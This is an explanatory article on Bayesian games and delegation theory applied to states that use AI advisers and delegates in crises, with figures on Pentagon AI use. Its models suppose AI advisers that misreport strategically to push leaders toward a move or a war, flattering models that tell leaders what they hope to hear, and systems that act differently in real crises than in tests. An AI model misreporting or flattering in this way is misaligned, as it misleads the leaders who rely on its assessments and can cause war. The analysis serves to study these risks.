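# AI agents acting for states under incomplete information: game-theoretic models and their limits

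## Games in which the players do not know everything about each other

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Its older models assume that every player knows who is involved, what each can do, and how much each values every outcome. In a game of incomplete information, some players do not know a basic feature of the game, such as another player's payoffs, options or beliefs. Rival states are usually in this position, and they remain in it when they hand some of their analysis or decisions to AI systems.

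In a simple example, two states dispute a strip of border territory. The challenger decides whether to send troops in, and if it sends them, the defender decides whether to fight. Each state's leadership is a principal, the party on whose behalf an AI system advises or acts. The challenger's leaders consult an AI adviser that estimates how the defender would respond, but they make the choice themselves. The defender's leaders also use an AI delegate, a system with authority to make some choices itself, such as putting air-defence units on higher alert.

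The challenger does not know how strong the defender's forces are, what the delegate may do without asking anyone, or the defender's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept the losses of fighting rather than concede. The defender cannot see the adviser's estimate or tell how much weight the challenger's leaders give it. Each side must also guess what the other is guessing about it, a problem that delayed the theory for years.

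### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of strategies. A strategy is a full plan for what the player will do in each situation it might face. A payoff is a number for how much the player values an outcome, scaled so that a player choosing between risky options prefers the one with the higher average payoff.

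The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) has a convenient example. Two countries want the same patch of territory, and each can mobilise its forces or refrain. If both mobilise, war is likely. If neither does, they will probably agree on a division. If only one does, it takes everything without a fight. Here are some illustrative numbers, with Country 1's payoff first in each pair:

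| | Country 2 mobilises | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 mobilises** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Country 1 refrains** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The mathematician John Nash proved in his doctoral thesis that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). The mobilisation game has three. In two of them, exactly one country mobilises, and the other refrains because it gets 1 by refraining and would get 0 by mobilising. In the third, each country mobilises with probability one half. Mobilising then brings 3 or 0 with equal probability, and refraining brings 2 or 1, so both average 1.5 and neither country has a reason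 to change. The concept suits states in a crisis because it does not rely on a court or a treaty to enforce promises.

So far, both countries have known all the payoffs in the table. But the Academy notes in a footnote that some governments might find the humiliation of backing down worse than war. Suppose that Country 2's payoff for backing down is −1 instead of 1. It now does better by mobilising whatever Country 1 does (0 against −1, or 3 against 2). If Country 1 cannot tell whether the true payoff is 1 or −1, it has incomplete information, meaning that it does not know which game it is playing.

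Imperfect information is easy to confuse with incomplete information. A player has imperfect information when it knows the rules but has not seen all the earlier moves, whether by other players or by chance. In poker, for example, everyone knows the rules and the odds of every deal but can't see the other players' cards. By the 1960s game theorists had studied such games at length, but they had very little to offer a player who did not know the rules.

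### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist at Berkeley, changed this with a three-part paper, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). He called the restriction to complete information a major deficiency of existing theory, since people in economic, political and military situations often lack important facts about the "game" they are playing. He also proposed an explanation for why nobody had got further.

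To predict what the defender will do, the challenger needs a belief about the defender's payoffs, which Harsanyi called a first-order expectation. But the defender's behaviour also depends on what it believes about the challenger's payoffs, so the challenger needs a belief about that belief, a second-order expectation. Then it needs a belief about what the defender thinks the challenger thinks of the defender's payoffs, and so on without end. The number of expectations at each order also grows with the number of players. With five states, each has to form four first-order expectations and sixteen second-order ones.

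A first-order expectation can be written as a probability distribution over the rival's possible payoffs, and a second-order one as a distribution over such distributions. Robert Aumann, a mathematician in Jerusalem, had shown how to deal with the technical problems that follow, but Harsanyi complained that the resulting model would still be far too cumbersome to use. According to the 1994 Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, game theorists had thought the difficulty insurmountable.

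Harsanyi began by showing that three kinds of ignorance can all be modelled as ignorance about payoffs. A player may not know what physical result a set of actions will produce, how much someone values that result, or which actions someone has available. In his example, one side does not know how many firearms the other has. An analyst can treat this as doubt about how much damage the enemy would do by firing half of them, or as doubt about whether the enemy is able to fire a thousand at all. An action that a player cannot take is equivalent, in the analysis, to one that it can take but never will because the payoff is ruinous. So if the challenger does not know whether the AI delegate has authority to open fire, the modeller can suppose that it has, and make the challenger unsure whether using that authority would carry a prohibitive penalty for the delegate.

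### Harsanyi's solution

The next step was to combine everything a player privately knows that matters to the game into the player's type. A type includes the player's strength, its aims and its beliefs about the other players. Two challengers with the same army and the same ambitions are different types if their advisers have told them different things about the defender. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) add in *Lecture 13* that the information players hold unequally need not bear on payoffs.

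Harsanyi then imagined that, before anyone acts, a lottery draws one type for each player from a probability distribution over every possible combination of types. Each player learns only its own type, but all the players know the distribution. This distribution is the common prior, from which every player's beliefs are assumed to derive. Textbooks often treat chance as an extra player called "nature", as Ohio State's *Bayesian Games* does.

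Harsanyi replaced a game of incomplete information with one of complete but imperfect information, which existing methods could handle. The states are then like poker players, who know the rules, including the odds of the deal, but cannot see each other's hands. Nobody has to believe that a lottery really assigned the players' types. Harsanyi offered another reading, in which each player is drawn at random from a hypothetical population containing all its possible types, but the mathematics is the same.

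What happens to the regress is easiest to see with numbers. Let the defender be either firm, meaning that it will fight if challenged, or soft, meaning that it will yield. The challenger's AI adviser has studied the defender and produced a report that is either alarming or reassuring. The report is fallible, and only the challenger sees it. Suppose that the common prior is:

| | Alarming report | Reassuring report |
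|---|---|---|
| **Defender is firm** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Defender is soft** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

This table determines the players' beliefs of every order, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. The rule says that the probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. The probability of an alarming report is 0.6, and the probability that the report is alarming and the defender is firm is 0.4. So the challenger's first-order belief that the defender is firm is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, after an alarming report, and 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, after a reassuring one.

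A firm defender can do the same calculation. It knows that it is firm, so it gives probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, to the challenger having an alarming report. Its second-order belief is therefore that there is a 0.8 probability that the challenger puts its firmness at two thirds, and a 0.2 probability that the challenger puts it at one quarter. A soft defender gives an alarming report a probability of only 0.4. The challenger knows all this too, so the same four numbers determine its third-order beliefs and the beliefs at every later order.

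This approach relies on a strong assumption, the common prior. Harsanyi defended it by arguing that differences between players come from differences in their information. Before the lottery nobody has any private information, so everyone should start with the same probabilities. The encyclopaedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* calls this argument the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann later proved that if two people share a prior and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. There is serious doubt that rival governments ever share a prior in this sense, though equilibrium can still be defined without one.

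### The formal definitions

A Bayesian game, then, is a game in which chance first draws each player's type, each player learns only its own, and all then choose. In the notation of UBC's *Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes, it consists of:

- a set of players N;
- for each player i, a set of actions Aᵢ;
- for each player i, a set of possible types Θᵢ;
- for each player i, a payoff function uᵢ, which depends on everyone's actions and everyone's types;
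- for each player i, beliefs about the other players' types.

Harsanyi's own definition is nearly the same. He first described the original game by listing strategies, types, payoff functions and a separate set of beliefs for each player, R₁ to Rₙ. He then defined a second game in which he replaced the separate beliefs with a common prior, R*, and kept everything else. The two games are equivalent only if applying Bayes' rule to R* gives each player's original beliefs.

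A strategy in such a game, written sᵢ, assigns an action to each type that the player might be. A state that knows it is firm still needs a plan for being soft, because its rival does not know which type it is and has to consider what both would do.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a plan for every type of every player such that no type gains, given its beliefs, by changing its own plan. In symbols, for every player i and every type θᵢ, the action sᵢ(θᵢ) has to be a choice of a from Aᵢ that makes this sum as large as possible:

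Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) · uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "everyone except i", and the sum runs over all the combinations of types the others might have. Each term is player i's payoff from playing a when the others follow their plans for those types, multiplied by the probability of that combination given that i has type θᵢ. Harsanyi showed that these equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the game that includes the lottery.

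Harsanyi later used the same idea to explain the third equilibrium of the mobilisation game, in which each government decides at random whether to mobilise. It is hard to see why any government would do this. In a 1973 paper he supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons that only that player knows. Each type then has a definite best action, but its rival cannot see the type and so can only assign probabilities to what it will do. As the private variations shrink towards zero, these probabilities approach those of the original equilibrium.

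### A challenger and a defender

In the border dispute, suppose the challenger gets 0 if it stays out, gains 4 if it moves and the defender yields, and loses 6 if it moves and the defender fights. If q is the probability the challenger assigns to the defender being firm, its expected payoff from moving is 4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q. The challenger moves only if this is above 0, which means q must be below 0.4. The expected payoff is 1 at q = 0.3 and −1 at q = 0.5.

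The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. If fighting would cost the challenger 16 instead of 6, the threshold would drop to 0.2, and a fairly small chance of meeting a firm defender would keep the challenger out. The defender's actual type does not enter the calculation, so a soft defender is safe if the challenger puts q above 0.4, and a firm one will end up at war if the challenger puts q too low.

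Suppose the defender's payoff is 0 if the challenger stays out and −4 if the defender yields. Fighting gives a firm defender −2 and a soft one −8, so the firm type prefers to fight and the soft type prefers to yield.

With the prior from the earlier table, the defender is firm with probability 0.5. A challenger with no adviser would stay out. A challenger with an adviser holds back after an alarming report, when q is two thirds, and moves after a reassuring one, when q is one quarter and its expected payoff is 4 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. This plan and the defender's plan, "fight if firm, yield if soft", form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium because none of the four types can do better by deviating. The challenger moves with probability 0.4. With probability 0.1 it moves against a firm defender and the two sides fight, even though the adviser has given the challenger the correct odds.

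In a second equilibrium, both types of defender plan to fight, so the challenger never moves. Nobody gains by changing plans, because the challenger would lose 6 by moving and the soft defender loses nothing by planning a fight it never has to carry out. But if the challenger did send troops across the border, the soft defender would abandon its threat, since it would rather lose 4 than 8. The plans still form a Nash equilibrium because Nash's definition requires only that each plan be optimal given what actually happens. Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash and Harsanyi, had already proposed a stricter standard for games with several moves, under which threats have to be worth carrying out.

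Perfect Bayesian equilibrium applies that standard to games with hidden types. Beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and each later choice must be optimal given the beliefs held at that point. The soft defender therefore has to yield if challenged, which rules out the strange equilibrium. In the equilibrium that remains, a firm defender that initially gave a probability of 0.2 to the challenger having received a reassuring report knows, once challenged, that it did, because no other type challenges. Bayes' rule doesn't apply when a player takes an action that the plans say no type will ever take, because it would require dividing by zero. The analyst then has to choose what the other players believe, and different choices can support different equilibria. Crises often include moves that somebody thought would never happen, so analysts should always check what a model assumes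 about beliefs after such moves.

### The arms-control connection

Kuhn and colleagues note that military agencies were at first the main funders of game theory in the United States, supporting work on problems such as missile defence and duels between fighter aircraft, and later on deterrence. Arms control became another application in the 1960s. In *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2005), Aumann says that Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, began working with the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on inspection in 1964. He says a larger project on the Geneva disarmament negotiations with the Soviet Union followed in 1965, and names Harsanyi and Selten among the people who worked on it.

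How much Harsanyi's theory owes to the agency is less clear than some retellings suggest. Lecture notes from UC San Diego describe a series of government-financed studies that "culminated" in his three papers. The encyclopaedia entry instead says that his theory helped provide the basis for the agency's project, and dates his consulting to 1966–68. The dates support the encyclopaedia, at least for the central idea. Harsanyi read the original version at a conference in Princeton in April 1965, and the journal had a manuscript by June. His published acknowledgements thank the National Science Foundation, which is a government body, and the Ford Foundation, but do not mention the arms-control agency. However, he revised the paper in June 1966 and again in June 1967, and he thanked Aumann and his colleague Michael Maschler, who both worked on the agency's project, for discussions that had improved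 it. The project therefore quite possibly had some influence on his theory.

Aumann and Maschler's use of the theory is much better documented. They noticed that the Geneva negotiators met repeatedly and that neither side knew how many weapons the other held. The Soviet side might learn something about American stocks from any American proposal, and so change what it did in later rounds. With Richard Stearns, they developed a theory of repeated games with incomplete information in reports to the agency between 1966 and 1968. Sorin's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, a review of the 1995 book that collected the reports, describes the basic model. Chance picks one game from a finite set, and the players then play it repeatedly. In the simplest version, one player knows which game it is and the other has to learn what it can from the first player's moves.

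To illustrate this result, suppose a state wants to smuggle banned parts past a rival's patrols. There are two routes, north and south, but only one is passable. Each is equally likely to be the passable one, and only the smuggler knows which it is. Every night the smuggler picks a route while the rival picks one to guard. A shipment gets through if it takes the passable route and the rival is guarding the other. Afterwards, the rival learns which route the smuggler used, but not whether the parts arrived.

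On a single night the smuggler should use the passable route, and it succeeds half the time. If it does the same every night, the rival knows which route to guard from the second night on, so the smuggler can expect to get only half a shipment through in a hundred nights. As Aumann told Hart, "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it". If the smuggler instead ignores what it knows and tosses a coin each night, it picks the passable route half the time and the rival learns nothing from its choices. A quarter of its shipments then get through, which makes 25 over the hundred nights.

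The general theorem covers cases in which the informed player uses only part of what it knows. Let p be the rival's initial probability that the north route is the passable one, and let u(p) be what the informed player can secure per round by ignoring its knowledge. In the smuggling game u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is one half. If the informed player lets its choices depend partly on what it knows, it can move the rival's belief to different values that average out to p, and secure the corresponding average of the values of u. The most it can secure per round in the long run is therefore the value at p of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. (A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points.) In a game of n rounds, the amount it can secure per round exceeds that figure by at most a constant divided by √n. In the smuggling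 game u is already concave, so the smuggler gains nothing by revealing part of what it knows, and tossing a coin is its best long-run policy. In games where u lies below the concave function at p, the informed player does better by deliberately revealing some information.

That result applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Disarmament is different because both sides may prefer a deal to an arms race. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns studied games like this in the last of the reports. They found situations in which cooperation is possible and would benefit both players, but no equilibrium includes it because neither can trust what the other reveals.

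## Who counts as a player when a state uses AI

Anyone who models a crisis as a game must first list the players. When a state uses AI, whether the AI system belongs on that list depends partly on what the system does.

### What armed forces use AI for

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff commercial AI models for office work and other tasks. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports an official's estimate that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, and that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. Roughly 80,000 used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. A day later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from other remarks by a top official. The two figures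 are hard to reconcile, but on either count most of the workforce has tried the portal. Staff have also used it to build 100,000 agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The portal began with Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The Pentagon plans to put such models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

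The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is closer to the fighting. It combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up target selection. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In November the office that supports Maven became the Super Intelligence Office, with a mission to create an "SI-First" military (Newsroom America 2026, *Department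 of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*).

Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 agreement is narrower because it doesn't specify how much AI may contribute to the warnings and assessments a president sees before deciding.

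User numbers don't show how much AI influences a particular decision, or how many of those 100,000 agents can act without a person's approval. A game theorist needs to count an AI system as a player only if the result of a crisis depends on the system's objective, which here means a ranking of outcomes that predicts what the system will do.

### The AI as an instrument

In the same border dispute, the payoff for moving is again 4 if the defender yields and −6 if it fights. The report is still fallible, and the probability that the defender is firm is two thirds when the report is alarming and one quarter when it is reassuring.

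If the AI is an instrument, the game tree starts with chance, which jointly draws the defender's type and the AI's report. The challenger sees the report and stays out, which ends the game, or challenges. If it challenges, the defender, which knows its own type, fights or yields. The AI has no decision nodes, and its quality affects the game only through the probabilities at chance's move.

This version lets us calculate the value of accuracy. Without the report, the challenger would stay out and get 0. With it, the challenger moves 40% of the time and averages 1.5 when it does, so the report is worth 0.6. A perfect report would be worth 2, because the challenger would move exactly when the defender was soft. The difference of 1.4 comes from false alarms, when the defender is soft but the report is alarming, and false reassurance, when the defender is tough but the report is reassuring. False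 alarms have probability 0.2 and each forgoes a gain of 4, which lowers the average payoff by 0.8. False reassurance has probability 0.1 and each instance loses 6, which lowers the average by 0.6. A developer who looked only at the worst single mistake would therefore fix false reassurance first, even though false alarms lower the average payoff more.

The weakness of this version is that the probabilities are fixed, so the report cannot depend on what the challenger's leaders hope to hear or what they plan to do with it. A language model that tended to agree with whoever was asking would break that assumption, and the calculation above would overstate its value.

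### The AI as an adviser with its own objective

Now suppose that the AI adviser chooses what to tell the leaders. Chance again draws the defender's type and the evidence, which is either alarming or reassuring. The adviser sees the evidence and sends the leaders a message. The leaders see the message but not the evidence and choose whether to move, and the defender responds as before. The game now has three sets of payoffs and includes a game of communication inside the challenger's government. Game theorists call this communication cheap talk because sending a message does not itself change anyone's payoff and the leaders cannot check whether it is true.

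Suppose the adviser has the same objective as the challenger, except that the gain from a successful move is multiplied by a number B. After alarming evidence, moving is worth 4B/3 − 4 to the adviser, which is positive only if B is above 3. After reassuring evidence, it is worth 3B − 1.5, which is positive if B is above 0.5. An adviser with B between 0.5 and 3 therefore does best by reporting honestly, even if its objective gives success nearly three times the weight that the challenger's does.

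An adviser with B = 4 would send the reassuring message whatever it saw. Leaders who knew this would learn nothing from the message and would stay out, so the challenger would lose the 0.6 that the report was worth. The adviser would also do worse by its own objective, getting 0 instead of the 4.2 it would have averaged if it could have committed to honesty.

In this example the failure of communication makes the challenger more cautious. Davis (2021), in *War as an Internal Information Problem*, a preliminary draft, shows how it can cause a war. State A offers State B a share of something worth 1, and B either accepts or goes to war. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes everything. A's strength is high, medium or low. B knows which, but A's leader does not and has to rely on an intelligence agency. Here are some illustrative numbers:

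| A's strength | A's chance of winning | Smallest share B accepts | What A then keeps | A's average payoff from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Low | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

A always does better with a deal than with a war. But suppose the agency counts a victory double. When strength is medium, war is worth 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the agency and the deal is worth 0.6. The agency therefore reports high strength, hoping that the leader will make an offer B will refuse. When strength is low, A cannot win, so the agency tells the truth.

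A leader who hears "high" can infer only that A's strength is not low. If the three levels were equally likely initially, high and medium are now equally likely. Offering 0.4 gives the leader 0.6 for certain. Offering 0.1 gives the leader 0.9 if A's strength is high and a war worth 0.4 if it is medium, for an average of 0.65. The leader therefore offers 0.1, and the states fight whenever A's strength is medium, which is one time in three. If the agency is unbiased, there is an equilibrium in which it always tells the truth and the states always reach a deal.

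Davis admits that it is implausible for B to know A's strength better than A's leader does. He assumes it to show that a government's internal problems are enough to cause a war, even without uncertainty about the enemy. The result also depends on the leader finding the gamble attractive. If the probability of high strength were below 0.4 after the leader ruled out low strength, the leader would offer 0.4 and avoid war, but would concede too much whenever A was strong.

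### Leaders who are biased towards war

In Davis's model, the leader wants what is best for the country. Davis took his measure of bias from Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War*, in which the leader is the one who is biased. They define political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A general who would keep much of the plunder, or win glory that ordinary citizens would not share, has a bias above 1. A politician who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

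Let a war cost each country a fraction C of its wealth, and let the winner take a fraction G of the loser's. A leader with bias B, whose country has wealth w and wins with probability p, wants to attack a country with wealth v if

B · p · G · v > [C + (1 − p) · G] · w

The left side is the expected gain as the leader weighs it, and the right side is the expected loss. Jackson and Morelli prove that two countries with unbiased leaders never fight if one can pay the other to keep the peace and the recipient can commit to doing so. Because war destroys wealth, some payment always leaves both countries better off. With biased leaders, there may be no payment that both leaders prefer to war, even if they know everything about each other's strength.

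One might expect citizens to want an unbiased leader. If payments are possible, however, a biased one can be useful, as an adaptation of Jackson and Morelli's own example shows. Two countries each have wealth of 100 and equal chances of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country chooses either an unbiased leader or one with a bias of 2.5. The average results for their citizens are:

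| | Country 2's leader is unbiased | Country 2's leader is biased |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1's leader is unbiased** | 0, 0 | −8, 8 |
| **Country 1's leader is biased** | 8, −8 | −10, −10 |

A biased leader expects a gain of 2.5 × 20 = 50 and a loss of 30 from war, for a net gain of 20. A payment of 8, which the leader values at 20, would make peace equally attractive. An unbiased opponent expects to lose 10 from war, so it pays the 8. If both leaders are biased, both want to fight and no payment can prevent war. When each country chooses its leader without randomizing, there are two equilibria, and in each of them exactly one country picks a biased leader.

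Nobody fights in equilibrium in that example, but the countries know all the numbers when they choose. Jackson and Morelli also consider a case where one country picks its leader before it is known whether the spoils will be 40 or 60. A bias of 3 extracts 10 if the spoils are 40 but leads to war if they are 60. A bias of 2 avoids war either way and extracts 5 or 10. If there is a 90% chance that the spoils will be 40, the bias of 3 averages 8 and the bias of 2 averages 5.5, so the country chooses the bias of 3 and accepts a 10% chance of war. Krainin and Slinkman (2017) later extend the model to long-serving leaders in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* and find that a country able to select its leader always selects one biased towards war.

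### How much of this applies to AI

Both models require only a gap between the objective that guides the system's choices and the state's objective, so they can apply to an AI system even though it has no share in the plunder and no budget to protect. Training could easily create such a gap. If a developer rewarded a planning system for the number of targets it helped to strike, a figure officials already cite with pride, the system might behave as though it had a bias well above 1.

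Jackson and Morelli's model applies most directly to an AI delegate. Like citizens picking a leader, whoever sets the delegate's aggressiveness is tempted to make it more warlike than they are. This helps them only if the rival can see the setting and believes that nobody will change it.

Davis's model is harder to apply because the agency misreports strategically, saying "high" because of what the leader will do on hearing it. Many errors in AI systems aren't strategic. A system trained on flattering accounts of its own side's weapons might overrate them every time, regardless of what anyone planned to do. Leaders who know about this kind of error can often correct for it, as they would with a faulty instrument. They can't correct the reports of Davis's agency, because it sends the same message in two different situations. An analyst could try to distinguish the two problems by giving a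 system identical evidence and varying only what it is told about the leaders' plans. If the assessments change, it is a mistake to treat the system as an instrument.

The models also assume that the leader knows how biased the adviser is, but governments may have little idea what objective their AI systems have. In Davis's game, a leader who wrongly trusted the agency would make the low offer after every report of "high", even when high strength was unlikely. If the probability of high strength, given that it isn't low, is one quarter, a leader aware of the bias would offer 0.4 and avoid war, while a trusting leader would offer 0.1 and fight three times out of four. On the other hand, a leader who distrusts advisers has a reason to ignore them even when they are right. Davis speculates that this may partly explain why Donald Trump disregarded intelligence briefings in his first term.

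AI has an advantage here because a government can test the same system on thousands of hypothetical crises, which no intelligence agency would accept. In the border dispute, an unbiased adviser should stop recommending a move once the probability that the defender is firm reaches 0.4. If a system keeps recommending a move until that probability reaches q, its bias is 1.5q/(1 − q). A system that switched at 0.6 would have a bias of 2.25, which the challenger could tolerate because honest reporting breaks down only above 3. This method works only if the system behaves in a real crisis as it does in tests.

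### The AI as a delegate

When the challenger uses an AI delegate, its leaders move first in the game tree, choosing the delegate's instructions before they know anything about the crisis. Chance then draws the defender's type and the evidence. The delegate sees the evidence and moves or stays out, within the limits of its instructions, and the defender responds. The leaders make no further choices, but they still bear the consequences.

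Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants the US military to treat AI agents as subordinates who act on a commander's intent even when they can't reach the commander. His practical experience comes from a hobby project in which dozens of agents search for underpriced computer hardware. He adds that giving an agent an order does not make it accountable, as it would a human subordinate, so the commander has to take responsibility for the risk.

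The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the standard model of such instructions in the 1970s. In this model, the principal cannot see the facts and cannot pay the delegate for good results, so it fixes a set of permitted actions and lets the delegate choose among them. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) summarises his main finding that the principal should allow the delegate more discretion the more closely their preferences match.

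The border dispute has only two actions, so the leaders can give a delegate either full discretion or none. A delegate with B between 0.5 and 3 moves only on reassuring evidence and earns the challenger the full 0.6. A delegate with B = 4 moves on any evidence, which brings the challenger −1 on average, so the leaders should forbid it to move and accept 0. They would also get 0 from an adviser with the same bias. If they misjudge the bias but discover it in time, they can ignore an adviser, but a delegate with permission to move will already have sent the troops.

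This version can show how instructions written in peacetime affect a crisis, and what happens when one state's machines interact with another's. It leaves out officers who might step in halfway, and it assumes that the delegate understands its instructions as the leaders meant them.

### Two loyal delegates and a bad outcome

It might seem that a state's problems are over once its delegate shares its aims and pursues them competently. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, show why they aren't. A delegation game has n principals and n delegates, one for each principal. Only the delegates act. The game lists two payoffs for every combination of their actions, one for each delegate and one for its principal, and these may differ. Sourbut and colleagues then define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

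- individual alignment, which is how similar a delegate's preferences are to its principal's (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are opposite);
- individual capability, which is the share of its attainable payoff that a delegate secures, given what the others do;
- collective alignment, which is how similar the delegates' preferences are to one another;
- collective capability, which is how far the delegates get from the worst equilibrium towards the highest possible average payoff, whether through communication, commitments or some other means.

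Before preferences are compared, each player's payoffs are shifted and rescaled to a standard form. Doubling all of a player's payoffs, or adding 5 to each, leaves its preferences unchanged, so it should not count as misalignment.

Suppose two rival states have each put an AI delegate in charge of the readiness of their forces. Each delegate can keep the forces at normal readiness or raise the alert. Both delegates have exactly the same payoffs as their principals:

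| | Delegate 2 stays normal | Delegate 2 raises alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegate 1 stays normal** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Delegate 1 raises alert** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other does, each delegate gets 1 more for its state by raising the alert. Both therefore raise it, and each state gets 1 when it would have got 3 if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to raise the alert. Each delegate is already perfectly aligned with its state and perfectly capable, so neither government could improve the outcome by making its own delegate more loyal or better at responding to its rival. If only one delegate refrained from raising the alert, its state would get 0.

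The loss can be much larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when the delegates are perfectly loyal and capable and the game has only one equilibrium, the loss in average payoff can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst payoffs. If the payoffs in the table were 98 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual alert, and 100 and 0 when only one side raises its alert, the states would lose an average of 96 out of a possible 100.

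Their main theorem limits the principals' loss to at most the sum of a term for disloyalty, a term for poor individual or collective capability, and a remainder. In the alert game, the delegates are loyal and individually capable and the remainder is zero, so the limit is (1 − collective capability) × (3 − 1). The delegates do no better than the equilibrium, so their collective capability is 0 and the limit is 2, which equals the states' average loss. If the delegates could close half the gap, the limit would fall to 1.

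The remainder covers a problem that Sourbut and colleagues call calibration. Suppose two loyal delegates negotiate a treaty that maximises their combined payoffs. One draft gives State 1 a payoff of 5 and State 2 a payoff of 2, and the other gives them 3 and 5. The second draft has the higher total, 8 against 7. But if Delegate 1's payoffs are double its principal's, which does not affect its loyalty, the totals become 12 and 11 and the delegates choose the first draft. Neither draft is better for both states, but State 2 now gets 2 rather than 5 only because Delegate 1's payoffs are on a larger scale.

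Rival governments may well object to a standard that averages their payoffs with an enemy's. This objection doesn't matter in the alert game, because each state does worse by its own standard. The assumption that principals never act is a more serious problem in crises, when leaders can usually still phone each other. The delegates' game also has no hidden types, so a model of real rivals would have to combine it with Harsanyi's approach. A real delegate's capability would also be hard to measure. When Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play in randomly generated games, they found alignment much easier to infer than capability, because observers rarely see what would have happened if the delegates had played differently.

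### Misleading one's own delegate

The leaders must also decide what to tell the delegate about their aims, and sometimes they do better by lying to it. Dube (2026) works out exactly when lying helps in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*. The paper is motivated by advertisers who use automated bidders and people who use language models, but its main result holds for any principal that describes its aims to a proxy that acts on the description in a fixed way.

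Suppose the challenger's delegate asks how much the territory is worth, and the true answer is 4. A cautious developer has built the delegate to count only 40% of any gain its principal reports, and to move if the expected payoff calculated from that reduced gain is positive. If the leaders answer honestly, the delegate counts the gain as 1.6. The expected payoff it calculates is then negative even with reassuring evidence (0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 6 = −0.3), so it never moves and the challenger gets 0. If the leaders claim that the territory is worth 10, the delegate counts the gain as 4, moves only on reassuring evidence, and gives them an expected payoff of 0.6.

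Dube defines a proxy's within-range regret as the gap between the best result its principal could get from any report and the result of an honest one. He proves that this regret equals the most the principal can gain by misreporting, which is 0.6 in the example. Honesty is therefore the best policy exactly when an honest report already produces the best action that any report could produce. Because the regret covers only actions that some report could produce, it would be zero for a proxy that ignored its instructions and always stayed out. Nobody would have a reason to lie to such a proxy, but it would be useless.

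The theorem is close to being true by definition, and Dube says that the identity mainly generalises earlier findings about auctions. But it has a consequence for safety limits on delegates. Dube proves that when there is a single best action within the proxy's reach, honesty is no longer optimal if a limit stops the proxy from taking that action after an honest report but leaves it available through some other report. The 40% rule has this effect. A flat ban on crossing the border would keep the leaders honest, since lying would gain them nothing, but it would also give up the 0.6.

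Exaggeration is also risky. If the leaders claim the territory is worth 20, the cautious delegate treats it as worth 8 and still moves only when the evidence is reassuring. But if the developer removes the 40% rule in an update without telling the leaders, the delegate treats the territory as worth 20 and moves even when the evidence is alarming. The challenger's average payoff then drops from 0.6 to −1.

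Dube tested the theory on 25 language models from five companies. Each model bid for a client in a simulated auction, and software reduced any bid above 40. With every model, the client did better by overstating the item's value, and 17 of the models made the same bids and gave identical results, with the best report averaging 1.76 times the true value. The test provides little evidence about the safety training of real models, because Dube imposed the cap himself and the models did not know about it. If a model bids sensibly, the gain from exaggerating follows mathematically.

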